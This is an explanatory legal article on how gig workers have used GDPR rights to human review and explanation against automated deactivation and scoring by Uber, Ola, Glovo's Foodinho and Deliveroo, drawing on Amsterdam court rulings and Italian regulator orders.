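# Enforcing the GDPR right to human review against Uber, Ola, Glovo and Deliveroo

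## What the GDPR requires when software decides about a worker

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, limits what an organisation may leave to software when a decision seriously affects someone. It has applied since May 2018, and since 2020 drivers and couriers who find work through apps have used it against the companies behind those apps. According to findings of the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), reported by PPC Land (2026), the ride-hailing company Uber used software between 2018 and 2022 to track how drivers drove and how customers rated them. When the software flagged a driver for suspected fraud, it blocked the account before anyone at Uber had looked at the case. The driver earned nothing through Uber until the block ended. Whether or not the driver had cheated, the legal question is whether software may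 make that decision alone and, if it does, what the company owes the driver.

Blocking an account, or deactivation, is the harshest thing platform software does to a worker. Most of its work is routine, such as matching each passenger or order with a worker, setting the price, turning customers' ratings into a score and estimating the likelihood of fraud. All of this is usually called algorithmic management. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), a Dutch case note, Metikoš recounts that drivers who took Uber and its competitor Ola to court in Amsterdam asked how several of these systems worked, including those that matched passengers with drivers, calculated fares and produced a "fraud probability score". Ola also had software that docked a driver's pay for rides it classed as invalid, according to *The Ola & Uber judgments* by Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021).

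### The three conditions of Article 22

The central rule is Article 22(1) of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. It applies under three conditions: there is a decision about the person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly".

The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which lawyers cite as WP251, treat Article 22(1) as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, although the word "right" suggests that a driver has to invoke it. They were issued by the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board later replaced. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023, as the law firm Bristows pointed out in *Who is making the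 (automated) decisions?* (2024). A right that drivers had to invoke would be nearly useless, since a driver who cannot log in has no way of knowing whether a person or a program was responsible.

The Article 29 Working Party set a high threshold for the effects a decision must have, but its examples fit platform work well. It treats cancelling a contract as a legal effect. Decisions that affect someone's finances, deny them a job opportunity or put them at a serious disadvantage can be similarly significant, especially if the impact is prolonged or permanent. Permanent deactivation clearly meets the threshold. A temporary block probably does too, because the income stops at once. This is much harder to argue for a single ride assigned to another driver, even though thousands of such allocations add up to a worker's wage. The two sides disputed this point in Amsterdam.

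### Exceptions, safeguards and two kinds of breach

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three cases: the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

A platform will usually argue that the automated decision is necessary for its contract with the worker. The Article 29 Working Party interprets "necessary" strictly and says a solely automated decision does not qualify if another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. Its example of a case that may qualify is an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one vacancy and cannot draw up a shortlist without software. A platform with a huge workforce can make a similar argument from volume, but the argument is weaker for fraud, because staff would only have to look at the accounts that the software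 had flagged. Urgency is a better argument. A fraud in progress costs money until someone stops it, which might justify suspending an account for a few hours but does little to justify removing a driver permanently.

The other two exceptions, legal authorisation and consent, look less promising for platforms. The GDPR's preamble mentions laws that authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud and tax evasion, but a platform would need to identify such a law, and the law would need its own safeguards. Consent is a weak basis because a worker who must click "agree" to keep working has little choice.

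Where the contract or consent exception applies, Article 22(3) requires the company to put safeguards in place. At a minimum, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This is the right to human review. The Article 29 Working Party expects the reviewer to have the authority and ability to change the decision, and to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything the person adds.

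A platform can therefore break Article 22 in two ways. If no exception covers the block on the driver's account, the block is unlawful from the moment the software imposes it, even if the platform has an excellent appeals process. If an exception does cover it, the block itself may be lawful, but the platform still breaks the law if the driver's appeal receives only template replies. The right to human review thus presupposes that the automated decision was permissible. Public discussion tends to confuse the two violations, but their remedies differ. The company must stop deciding this way in the first case and add a real appeal in the second.

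### The right to an explanation, and how a platform can escape it

A driver can hardly contest a fraud flag without knowing what triggered it. Article 15 gives everyone a right of access, which covers a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them and certain facts about its use. When decisions are automated, Article 15(1)(h) also requires the organisation to disclose this and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for the person.

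The Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a formula or an algorithm, because few people could understand it. Lawyers at Covington explained in Privacy Laws & Business (2025) that a company also cannot refuse simply by claiming trade secrecy. It may have to show the protected material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy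 against the person's right to an explanation.

In April 2026 the AP published its own 31-page draft guidance on explaining automated decisions, with consultation open until 26 May, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). Under the draft, a company would have to give people a general account of how it decides, typically in its privacy statement. On request, it would also have to give a person the data it used about them and explain the causal link between that data and the outcome, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*. A driver could then find out which trips looked suspicious, as well as that Uber "uses trip data to detect fraud".

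Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, however, so the platform has no duty under it to offer human review if a person there assessed the driver's case before the block. On a narrow reading of Article 15(1)(h), the platform also has no duty to explain the decision, because that article refers to automated decision-making as Article 22 defines it and requires the information "at least in those cases". Gellert and colleagues report that Uber won on this ground in the first Amsterdam judgment on deactivation in 2021, after telling the court that a team of employees took the decisions. The drivers did not dispute this, so it counted as proven under Dutch procedure.

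Amsterdam's court of appeal adopted the narrow reading in 2023, partly because of the wording of the English and French texts of the GDPR, but that reading is open to challenge. Metikoš argues that "at least in those cases" could equally refer to automated decision-making in general, and notes that the Austrian regulator ordered an explanation in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. The second objection seems to me stronger than the first.

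An algorithm can largely determine a decision that a person formally makes, and the affected worker needs an explanation just as much as if the decision were fully automated. If the right to an explanation is read narrowly to cover only fully automated decisions, the driver still has a right to a copy of their data but has to guess how the software used it.

### When a person's involvement counts

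Whether a decision is solely automated therefore depends largely on what the person in the process does. According to the Article 29 Working Party, fabricated involvement does not count, so a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's output and has no actual influence on the result. Oversight counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, considers all the relevant data, and does so before the decision takes effect. An employee who reopens a driver's case a week after the driver was blocked is providing human review under Article 22(3), and the original decision remains automated.

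The AP has tried to make this test usable by issuing guidance. It published a draft for consultation in March 2025 and the final version on 23 July 2025, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The final version covers people, technology and design, process, and governance, and calls for reviewers to have genuine authority to override the software. It does not settle what counts as a "decision" or when a decision significantly affects somebody, as the regulator acknowledged in the announcement, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

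According to the March draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), assessors should be able to consider facts that the algorithm lacks. In one of its examples, software marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and an assessor sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another, a delivery service's software selects customer complaints for investigation based on the rating the customer gave, and a person checks whether the complaint is specific and serious or merely an attempt to harass the courier.

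Assessors with formal authority must also be able to use it in practice. The draft describes a manager who can see that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been told how to correct the system. It also cites research on Polish employment offices, where a handbook warned staff that the system recorded every change they made, and they rarely went against the algorithm for fear of punishment. The AP sets no minimum time per case, but warns that daily quotas can leave assessors too little time to reach an informed decision. The order in which assessors see information can also sway them, because someone who first reads "potential fraudster" on a screen will judge the rest of the file in that light.

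The AP's draft suggests two ways an outsider could check whether human involvement is real. The first is to count how often assessors reject the software's outcome. A low rate could mean either accurate software or inattentive staff, and the AP treats the count only as a starting point. The second, more revealing test is to give assessors deliberately wrong outputs and see whether they catch them. A platform that has run such a test can give a court better evidence than a job title such as "risk team", which shows very little.

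The Court of Justice of the European Union has also made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a human take the last step. In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a woman had failed to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA refused to disclose the factors in her score and their weights, and argued that its customers took the actual decisions. According to the *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the German court worried that SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it did not decide, and that the lender could not give one because it did not have the information. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In a document of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch government has read this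 as covering cases where a human takes the final decision.

The reasoning in *SCHUFA* could plausibly extend to a fraud score that a platform's staff follow almost every time, so that the score itself counts as the decision. But *SCHUFA* involved two separate companies, and treating the score as the decision closed a gap in legal protection that would otherwise have remained between them. There is no such gap when one platform both scores and blocks workers, so a court could instead ask whether the platform's staff had any real influence on the outcome.

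### Two routes of enforcement

A worker can go to court, but the first step is normally a request to the company, which under Article 12 has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. If the company refuses, it must give reasons and tell the worker that they can complain to a regulator or sue. Article 79 lets workers sue where the company has an establishment or where they live, which is how British drivers came to sue in Amsterdam. A court can order the company to hand over data, explain a decision or restore an account, and Article 82 provides for compensation. Drivers have difficulty getting evidence to contest the platform's account, because only the platform knows who looked at a file and for how long.

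A regulator can demand that information, order a company to change a practice for its whole workforce, and fine the company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. The fine goes to the state, so a driver who lost a month's income gets none of it.

When a company operates across the EU, the GDPR gives the lead to the authority in the country of its main establishment. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so when 171 French drivers took their grievances to a human rights organisation, which complained to the French regulator, the case passed to the AP, PPC Land reports. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board decides. This spares a company parallel proceedings over the same conduct, but workers in every other country depend on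 how quickly one authority acts. The AP's fine of €825 million for conduct that ended in 2022 came in August 2026, and Uber has appealed. A national authority can still handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own country or mainly affects people there. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued its orders on food couriers against the platforms' Italian companies.

Article 22 remains in force in the EU, though the European Commission has proposed amending it. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the United Kingdom has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. The British drivers, however, brought their Amsterdam claims under the original text.

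## Drivers against Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam courts, 2020–2023

The British App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) first tested these rules in October 2020, when it went to the Amsterdam District Court on behalf of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Three were from the UK, and a fourth, from Lisbon, had the support of the International Alliance of App-based Transport Workers, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had accused one driver of irregular trips and another of using software to manipulate the driver app. It gave them no further explanation and no chance to appeal.

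Two more cases were about access to data. On appeal they involved six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers, TaxiPoint reported. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021), James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam led all three actions. In February 2021, while the cases were pending, the two men won a UK Supreme Court ruling on Uber drivers' employment rights. Aslam was president of ADCU, and Farrar ran Worker Info Exchange (WIE), a non-profit that helps platform workers obtain and use their data.

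The employment dispute explains much of what the drivers asked for. They wanted to prove an employment relationship with the platforms, and Gellert and colleagues note that they regarded the degree of algorithmic control as important evidence. The academic chapter *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* treats the cases as strategic litigation and an unconventional use of data rights.

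Drivers from London and Lisbon could bring all their complaints to one court in Amsterdam because the Ola company they were suing, Ola Netherlands B.V., was also Dutch.

### The default judgment of February 2021

The first judgment came in a separate case and was, on paper, a complete win for the drivers. On 24 February 2021 the district court ruled for six other drivers, five British and one Dutch, whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1415). The court declared that Uber's decisions were solely automated, annulled them and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000. The six were also to receive just under €99,000 in total compensation, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*.

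However, Uber had not appeared in court. When a defendant does not appear, a Dutch court grants the claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded, so nobody had tested the drivers' account of how Uber made its decisions. Uber called the judgment "automatic and not considered" and said it had learned of the case only in April, because ADCU's representatives had not followed the proper procedure. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that bailiffs had delivered both the summons and the judgment to Uber's Amsterdam headquarters.

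Uber announced that it would ask the court to set the judgment aside, but what came of this is unclear. The judgment became public on 14 April, seven weeks after the ruling, and ADCU said that day that Uber had neither taken the drivers back nor paid them, according to Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing*.

One of the six, Abdifatah Abdalla, had more success in London. Uber had accused him of sharing his account after the app registered two login attempts minutes apart from distant places. Uber told Transport for London, which revoked his private hire licence a month later, so he could not drive for Uber's competitors either. On 12 April the City of London Magistrates' Court ordered Transport for London to return the licence, finding that "no investigation has taken place". The court criticised the regulator's readiness to accept Uber's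 evidence without checking it.

### The three contested rulings of March 2021

On 11 March 2021 the same court decided the three cases that Uber and Ola did contest. The Leiden law professor Zwenne (2022), in *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG*, quotes Uber's description of its procedure from the judgment in the deactivation case. According to Uber, software picked out potentially fraudulent activity. Depending on how serious or prolonged the activity was, Uber either warned the driver or had an employee of its risk team investigate. The employee followed internal protocols that listed indicators of different kinds of fraud, and could also consider other facts that experience suggested were relevant. If the employee found a consistent pattern of fraud, Uber could deactivate the account, but two members of the team had to agree. If they disagreed, a third investigated.

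The drivers did not dispute this account, so the court accepted it and found that the decisions were not solely automated. In just over two weeks, the court had reached opposite conclusions about Uber's fraud decisions. In both cases it relied on an account that the other side had not contested, so neither ruling is good evidence of what Uber's staff did.

The court did find one automated decision in the procedure. After a fraud signal, the software blocked the driver's access to the app, without human involvement, until the driver contacted an Uber employee. But Uber said at the hearing that it restored access as soon as the driver made contact. The court concluded that the block had no lasting effect and therefore did not affect the driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

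This is the weakest part of the ruling. How long an automatic block lasts depends on how quickly the driver can reach someone at Uber, but the court relied on Uber's description of how the system was meant to work. If Uber then deactivates the driver permanently, the loss of income may well have begun with the block. The AP took a stricter view of automatic deactivations when it fined Uber in 2026, according to *Automated decisions* by the French regulator CNIL.

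Uber had to give two of the drivers accused of fraud access to the data behind its decisions. Pitane Blue reported that drivers also won access to individual, anonymised scores, where Uber had wanted to give only an average.

The drivers had less success with the algorithms that distributed work. In the Uber data case, the court held that they had not adequately explained why the automatic matching of passengers and drivers affected them significantly. It reached the same conclusion about three of Ola's systems, which assigned trips, detected irregularities and compiled a profile of each driver's earnings. The court accepted that these systems influenced drivers' behaviour to some extent, but not that the influence was significant.

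Ola's automatic deductions for invalid rides were different because they changed what the driver was entitled to under the contract. The court ordered Ola to disclose the main assessment criteria and their role, so that drivers could check whether a deduction was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a court in Europe had recognised a right under the GDPR to an explanation of an automated decision. A single deduction might be small, but it was easy to identify and the driver had clearly lost money. To show a loss from trip assignment, a driver would first have to find out which rides had gone to someone else.

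### The appeal and the risk team in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on all three cases on 4 April 2023, in judgments ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793 (deactivation), :796 (Uber data) and :804 (Ola). WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a database entry on the deactivation case, wrongly numbers it :796 and states that all the decisions involved meaningful human intervention. The district court had reached that conclusion, but the court of appeal overturned it for three of the four drivers.

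On appeal the drivers argued that nobody at Uber had meaningfully intervened. Uber again pointed to its two employees. It said that its detection software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to find possible fraud, and that members of the risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that internal protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's output.

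The court found that Uber had not explained how the risk team's members influenced the decisions in practice, or made clear what qualifications they had. It saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or given them a chance to respond. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than a "purely symbolic act".

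The requirement that two employees agree, which had sounded like a strong safeguard in 2021, therefore did not help Uber. Two people who confirm the same signal without finding out anything new add little to it. In its protocols, Uber told staff to do more, but the protocols were not evidence that staff had done so.

The fourth driver lost. The driver did not dispute that Uber had interviewed them before the deactivation, and Uber's message had also described the conduct behind the decision. The court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. Because the decision was not solely automated, the driver's request for an explanation of it also failed.

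An interview is better evidence of human review than a protocol, because the driver can confirm that it happened and the interviewer may learn something missing from the software's data. But it does not show that the interviewer had the authority to overrule the software or took the driver's answers seriously. A platform could draw the wrong lesson from this part of the judgment and add a short phone call to an otherwise unchanged process.

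### Who had to prove it

Under Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a party that relies on a fact has to prove it unless a special rule or fairness requires otherwise. On that basis the drivers would have had to prove that no one in Kraków had properly looked at their cases, which they had no means of doing. But Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR require a company to be able to show that it complies.

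In the teaching slides *Opleiding praktische toepassing privacywet AVG*, Zwenne and Groeneveld (2024) ask whether the deactivation judgment reversed the burden of proof. They compare it with a ruling against Facebook three weeks earlier, in which the Amsterdam District Court explicitly held that the GDPR departs from the normal rule and that the company must prove its processing is lawful, partly because it holds most of the relevant information.

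According to BDK Advokati's summary, the court of appeal found that Uber had neither sufficiently disputed that it profiled the drivers nor sufficiently explained what its staff did. On a more cautious reading, this could mean only that a company with all the information must give a concrete answer to the drivers' claim, not that it bears the formal burden of proof. For drivers, the result is much the same either way. In 2021 Uber's description of its procedure was enough because nobody challenged it, but by 2023 a general description was no longer enough.

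### Matching, prices, ratings and scores

The other two appeal judgments dealt more with the platforms' everyday operations. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes that the court classed as automated decisions in the three cases. They include assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating a "fraud probability score" and deactivating accounts. The Ola drivers had asked about the fraud score, the "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. The court granted most of what the drivers in the three cases had requested.

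This probably matters more to most drivers than the deactivation ruling, because most never lose their account over alleged fraud, while software sets the fare and chooses the driver for every ride. The district court had found that drivers did not adequately explain why matching affected them significantly, but the court of appeal accepted that it did. If Article 22 covers these decisions, a platform has to justify making them without a person, and it is hard to see how staff could meaningfully assess every ride. However, the drivers were asking for information, and the court did not order either company to stop using the systems. WIE's separate 2026 collective claim against Uber asks for such an order.

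### What counts as an explanation

Uber and Ola objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Uber added that drivers could use information about its fraud checks to evade them, and that competitors could exploit it. The court did not accept this as a reason to withhold everything. According to BDK Advokati, it held that the exception in Article 15 limits the right to a copy of one's data and does not apply to information about automated decisions. Dutch law also allows a company to refuse access where necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others, but Metikoš reports that a complete refusal was neither. The companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

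The court required the companies to disclose the factors they had taken into account and the "weighting" of those factors at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. This goes against an influential 2017 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, who argued that Article 15 only requires a general description of how a system works, given before it takes any decision. Metikoš thinks the court arguably requires an explanation of the actual decision.

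He criticises the court's narrow reading of Article 15(1)(h), under which only people subject to solely automated decisions have this right. The court conceded that the Dutch text, read literally, could also cover decisions in which a person takes part. But it relied on the English and French wording, and on the provision's reference to Article 22(1) and (4), which follows the mention of automated decision-making, "including profiling". The court reasoned that this reference cannot be there only to define profiling, since Article 22(4) does not mention profiling, and so must limit the kind of decision-making covered.

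Metikoš answers that Article 22(4) does not mention solely automated decisions either, so the same argument would count against the court's own reading. The title of Article 22 also names profiling, and so covers all its paragraphs. Finally, the court relied on the European data protection authorities' guidance that people have a right to information about solely automated decisions. Metikoš points out that the guidance does not exclude such a right in other cases.

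Metikoš admits that the court's choice is understandable because the provision is so badly drafted. In practice, the choice meant that the driver whom Uber had interviewed got no explanation of why the software had issued the alert.

### What the court ordered, and how Uber responded

In the deactivation case, the court found that Uber had violated Article 22. It ordered Uber to give the three successful drivers meaningful information about the automated decisions and access to the personal data on which it had based the deactivations, in a form that would let them check whether the data were correct and Uber had used them lawfully. The order did not reinstate the drivers or require Uber to review their cases again. The drivers received the means to contest the decisions two years or more after losing their accounts.

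Uber did not comply fully. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that it had failed to give two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, the explanation they were owed. By then Uber had accrued €584,000 in penalties payable to the drivers, at €4,000 a day for 146 days, according to the claimants' own account, ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

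Uber had sent the two drivers more information about the risk team's work, but the court of appeal had already dismissed that work as symbolic, and the order was about the part done by software. Uber still did not disclose the profiling, factors or logic that had led to the deactivations. It argued again that the decisions had not been automated, and the judge refused to reopen that question.

Suppose, as an invented example, that software flags drivers who collect an unusual number of cancellation fees, because some drivers accept rides they don't intend to complete. If a driver receives a letter saying only that two specialists confirmed the fraud, he has nothing specific to dispute. With a useful explanation, the driver would learn that the software had counted cancelled rides, which rides and what period it had covered, and how much weight it had given them relative to other signals.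 He could then reply that a road had been closed that week and passengers had given up waiting.

Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reported that the court accepted the explanation Uber had given a third driver. Uber had therefore met the standard in at least one case, which makes it harder to believe that secrecy prevented it from telling the other two anything useful. The judge suggested that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model. She refused to suspend or cap the penalties, so each further day without an explanation would cost Uber another €4,000.

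## The Italian regulator's orders against Foodinho and Deliveroo

Inspectors from the Garante, the Italian regulator, went to the platforms' offices and had employees open the systems, whereas the Amsterdam judges had to rely on what the parties told them about Uber's software. The inspectors spent two days at Deliveroo's Italian company in June 2019 and two days in July at Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery platform Glovo. The Garante had opened both investigations on its own initiative, so no rider had to sue or prove anything.

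The Italian regulator, Garante Privacy, fined Foodinho €2.6 million on 10 June 2021, in order no. 234. According to its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), 18,684 riders had registered with the company at the time of the inspection, though fewer than 5,000 made a delivery in any one month.

### How a score decided who could work

Foodinho's riders booked one-hour slots in a weekly calendar and received orders only during those slots. Each rider had an "excellence score" from 0 to 100, and those with higher scores saw the calendar earlier. New riders started with a default score, and after 50 deliveries software calculated their score from five components.

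| Component | Weight | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| High-demand hours | 35% | Orders delivered in the busiest slots |
| Efficiency | 35% | Accepting orders within 30 seconds, not refusing them or handing them back, checking in on time |
| Customer feedback | 15% | Complaints about unprofessional conduct or badly carried goods |
| Experience | 10% | Number of orders delivered |
| Restaurant and shop feedback | 5% | Complaints about unprofessional conduct or a missing backpack |

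Only negative feedback affected the score. A rider could lose points for a thumbs-down but could not earn them back with a thumbs-up.

The Spanish data protection authority had obtained a Glovo document with the formula for high-demand hours and passed it to the Garante. The software counted the orders a rider had delivered in high-demand slots over the past 28 days, divided that number by 60 and capped the result at 1. But if the rider had chosen fewer than five such slots in seven days, those slots did not count.

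For example, a rider who works five high-demand slots a week and delivers 15 orders in them has 60 orders and all 35 points after four weeks. For the next two weeks, she can manage only four of these slots and delivers 12 orders a week. Neither week counts, so the software credits her with 30 orders and her score halves to 17.5 points, although her actual deliveries over the latest 28 days fell only from 60 to 54.

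The calendar now opens to her later, when riders with better scores have already taken many of the weekend evening slots. If she again gets only four high-demand slots, she falls to 8.75 points the following week. To recover, she has to book five high-demand slots, which is harder with a lower score.

Foodinho kept some places in each slot for a later booking round open to everyone regardless of score. It did not say how many, and the Garante concluded that these reserved places did not substantially change how the system worked.

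Once a slot began, an algorithm called Jarvis assigned orders. It used the rider's GPS position and vehicle, the pick-up and delivery addresses, and any special requirements for the order. It generally chose the rider nearest the pick-up point. Foodinho could adjust some local settings but could not change the algorithm, which belonged to its parent company. The Garante asked how Jarvis interacted with the excellence score but never got a full answer.

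### Why this breached Article 22

Foodinho denied that the score was a solely automated decision, arguing that people had set its parameters and could correct it by hand. The Garante rejected both arguments. People choose the parameters of any algorithm, but that does not involve them in the individual decisions that follow. People could correct the score when a rider complained about negative feedback, but feedback was only one of several inputs. The company had also told the inspectors that scoring was "generally automated".

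Foodinho next argued that the score had no significant effect, since it only set an order of priority when too many riders wanted the same slot. The Garante reasoned that riders without a slot received no orders and earned nothing, so the system determined their opportunities to work. The Amsterdam drivers had failed to establish a significant effect three months earlier, but the Garante had an easier task because Foodinho's own documents showed how the score affected riders' access to the calendar and therefore their income.

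The Garante sided with Foodinho on one point, accepting that the processing was necessary for the riders' contracts, so the exception in Article 22(2) applied. It gave no reasons, and the conclusion is debatable because Foodinho could have opened the calendar to all riders at once or drawn lots for popular slots. If the Garante had applied the strict test of necessity in the European guidelines, it might have had to prohibit the scoring system. Instead, Foodinho could keep the system as long as it added the safeguards in Article 22(3).

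Foodinho said riders could already contest automated decisions through a chat function, an email address and help desks. The Garante found no evidence that riders could use these channels for that purpose, or that they knew they had a right to contest the decisions. In its privacy notice, the company told riders that it made no automated decisions and created no profiles, so anyone who trusted the notice would have seen no reason to ask for human review.

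Foodinho had also taken no steps to check whether its algorithms produced accurate results or to prevent customers and restaurants from giving discriminatory ratings. Since November 2019, Italian law has prohibited platforms from reducing riders' work opportunities because they decline orders. Foodinho's efficiency component did much the same thing by deducting points for refusals.

### What Foodinho had to change

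The Garante gave Foodinho 60 days from receiving the order to:

- let riders obtain human intervention, express their views and contest automated decisions
- correct its privacy notices and processing records, and carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to riders
- set appropriate retention periods for the data it held
- restrict which employees could see which data
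- comply with the Italian rules on remote monitoring of workers, which require a union agreement or permission from the labour inspectorate.

Foodinho also had to start two kinds of checks within 60 days and finish them within another 90. First, it had to verify regularly that its algorithms' results were correct, to minimise errors and comply with the ban on discrimination. Second, it had to introduce safeguards against improper or discriminatory use of ratings, and repeat this check whenever it changed how feedback counted towards the score.

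These orders went further than anything the Amsterdam drivers obtained, because they covered every rider and required Foodinho to look for errors that nobody had complained about. However, the Garante did not specify who should review a contested score, how quickly, or what information the reviewer needed. Foodinho had to report within 90 days on what it had done.

### Deliveroo's shifts and location tracking

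The Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million on 22 July 2021, in order no. 285. Deliveroo had about 8,000 riders in Italy and a simpler booking system (Garante Privacy, *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l*, 2021). The calendar opened every Monday at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00, and a rider's record determined which time applied. The system considered whether riders had made themselves available on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings, and whether they had turned up for booked shifts or cancelled them before the start.

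Deliveroo said riders could cancel a shift in advance or refuse an order without harming their record, though the system stored both cancellations and refusals. If a rider did not accept an order within 60 seconds, the software offered it to someone else. The company also said it attached customers' ratings to the order, not to the rider.

Deliveroo's app recorded riders' locations every 12 seconds while they were online (Foodinho's did so every 15). Deliveroo used this information to assign orders, time each stage of a delivery, and investigate fraud. It told the inspectors that only customer service staff could see where a rider was. When the inspectors opened the accounting system, they found that staff using it could look up past orders and the routes riders had taken. Another system listed each rider's orders that had deviated from the software's estimates, and Deliveroo kept these records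 for six years.

Deliveroo Italy's main legal defence was that it handled contracts, rider support and financial reporting, while its British parent, Roofoods, had complete control over profiling. The Garante fined the Italian company anyway. If the defence had succeeded, a platform could keep its local subsidiary out of reach of Article 22 by leaving the algorithm to a parent company abroad.

### The fine that Milan annulled

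Foodinho challenged its order in court, and in April 2022 the Tribunal of Milan annulled it. The judges agreed that the Garante had jurisdiction but thought the fine was too high. Resta (2023) explains in *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* that the €2.6 million fine was 7.29% of Foodinho's annual turnover, and the tribunal read the GDPR as capping fines at 4%. On those figures, Foodinho's turnover was about €36 million and the maximum fine about €1.4 million. The tribunal annulled the order because it believed it had no power to reduce the fine.

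The Garante appealed to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, which overturned the judgment on 22 September 2023 in order no. 27189. For the most serious violations, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage can therefore only raise the limit, and does so only for companies with turnover above €500 million. Foodinho's limit was €20 million. The tribunal's reading would have especially protected small local subsidiaries of large platforms.

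The Court of Cassation also held that a judge who considers a fine excessive can change the amount, as the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Supreme Court judges have the authority to review and potentially revise* points out. A company can therefore no longer overturn the whole order by showing that its fine is too high. The Garante could also act against Foodinho without waiting for its Spanish counterpart, provided that the Italian company itself made the decisions about its riders' data.

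The case went back for a new hearing, but Foodinho did not resume it, and the 2021 order became final. The principles that Resta lists from the ruling concern fines, the powers of judges and jurisdiction, not Article 22. The finding on the rider score therefore lacks the Court of Cassation's authority, though it binds Foodinho. The outcome also does not settle Deliveroo's fine or the second fine on Foodinho, which the companies could challenge separately.

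### A rider's death and the second Foodinho order

On 1 October 2022 Sebastian Galassi had a fatal road accident in Florence while delivering an order for Foodinho. Two days later his account received a message saying that Foodinho had deactivated it because he had not complied with the terms and conditions. Newspapers reported the message, and the Garante opened a new investigation, which led to order no. 675 of 13 November 2024 and a fine of €5 million.

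According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a manager told an employee to disable the account. Foodinho said this was meant to stop anyone else from using it. The system required a reason but did not offer death as an option, so the employee chose "other". The software then automatically sent its standard message.

Foodinho blamed human error. The Garante disagreed, because the system was set up to send this message whenever an account's status changed, whatever the reason. Other riders therefore received misleading information too. The message presented the deactivation as final and did not mention that riders could respond and get their accounts back.

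A person had decided to deactivate Galassi's account, so the deactivation was not solely automated. But the investigation also covered how Foodinho blocked riders in general. In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy and blocked 53,861. Only 36,545 riders made a delivery that year, so the number blocked must include repeated blocks or inactive accounts.

Before deactivating an account, Foodinho suspended it and gave the rider six days to respond. Its operations team assessed any response, and the company sent a termination letter if none came. Foodinho also blocked accounts for reasons such as an expired document or too much cash in hand. The software sent the notice of a block automatically, and an employee became involved only when the rider supplied what was missing. Foodinho admitted that bugs in its facial recognition check had registered failed attempts and could have led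 to unjustified blocks. The lack of earlier human involvement may be harmless for many other blocks, since it is easy to establish whether a document has expired.

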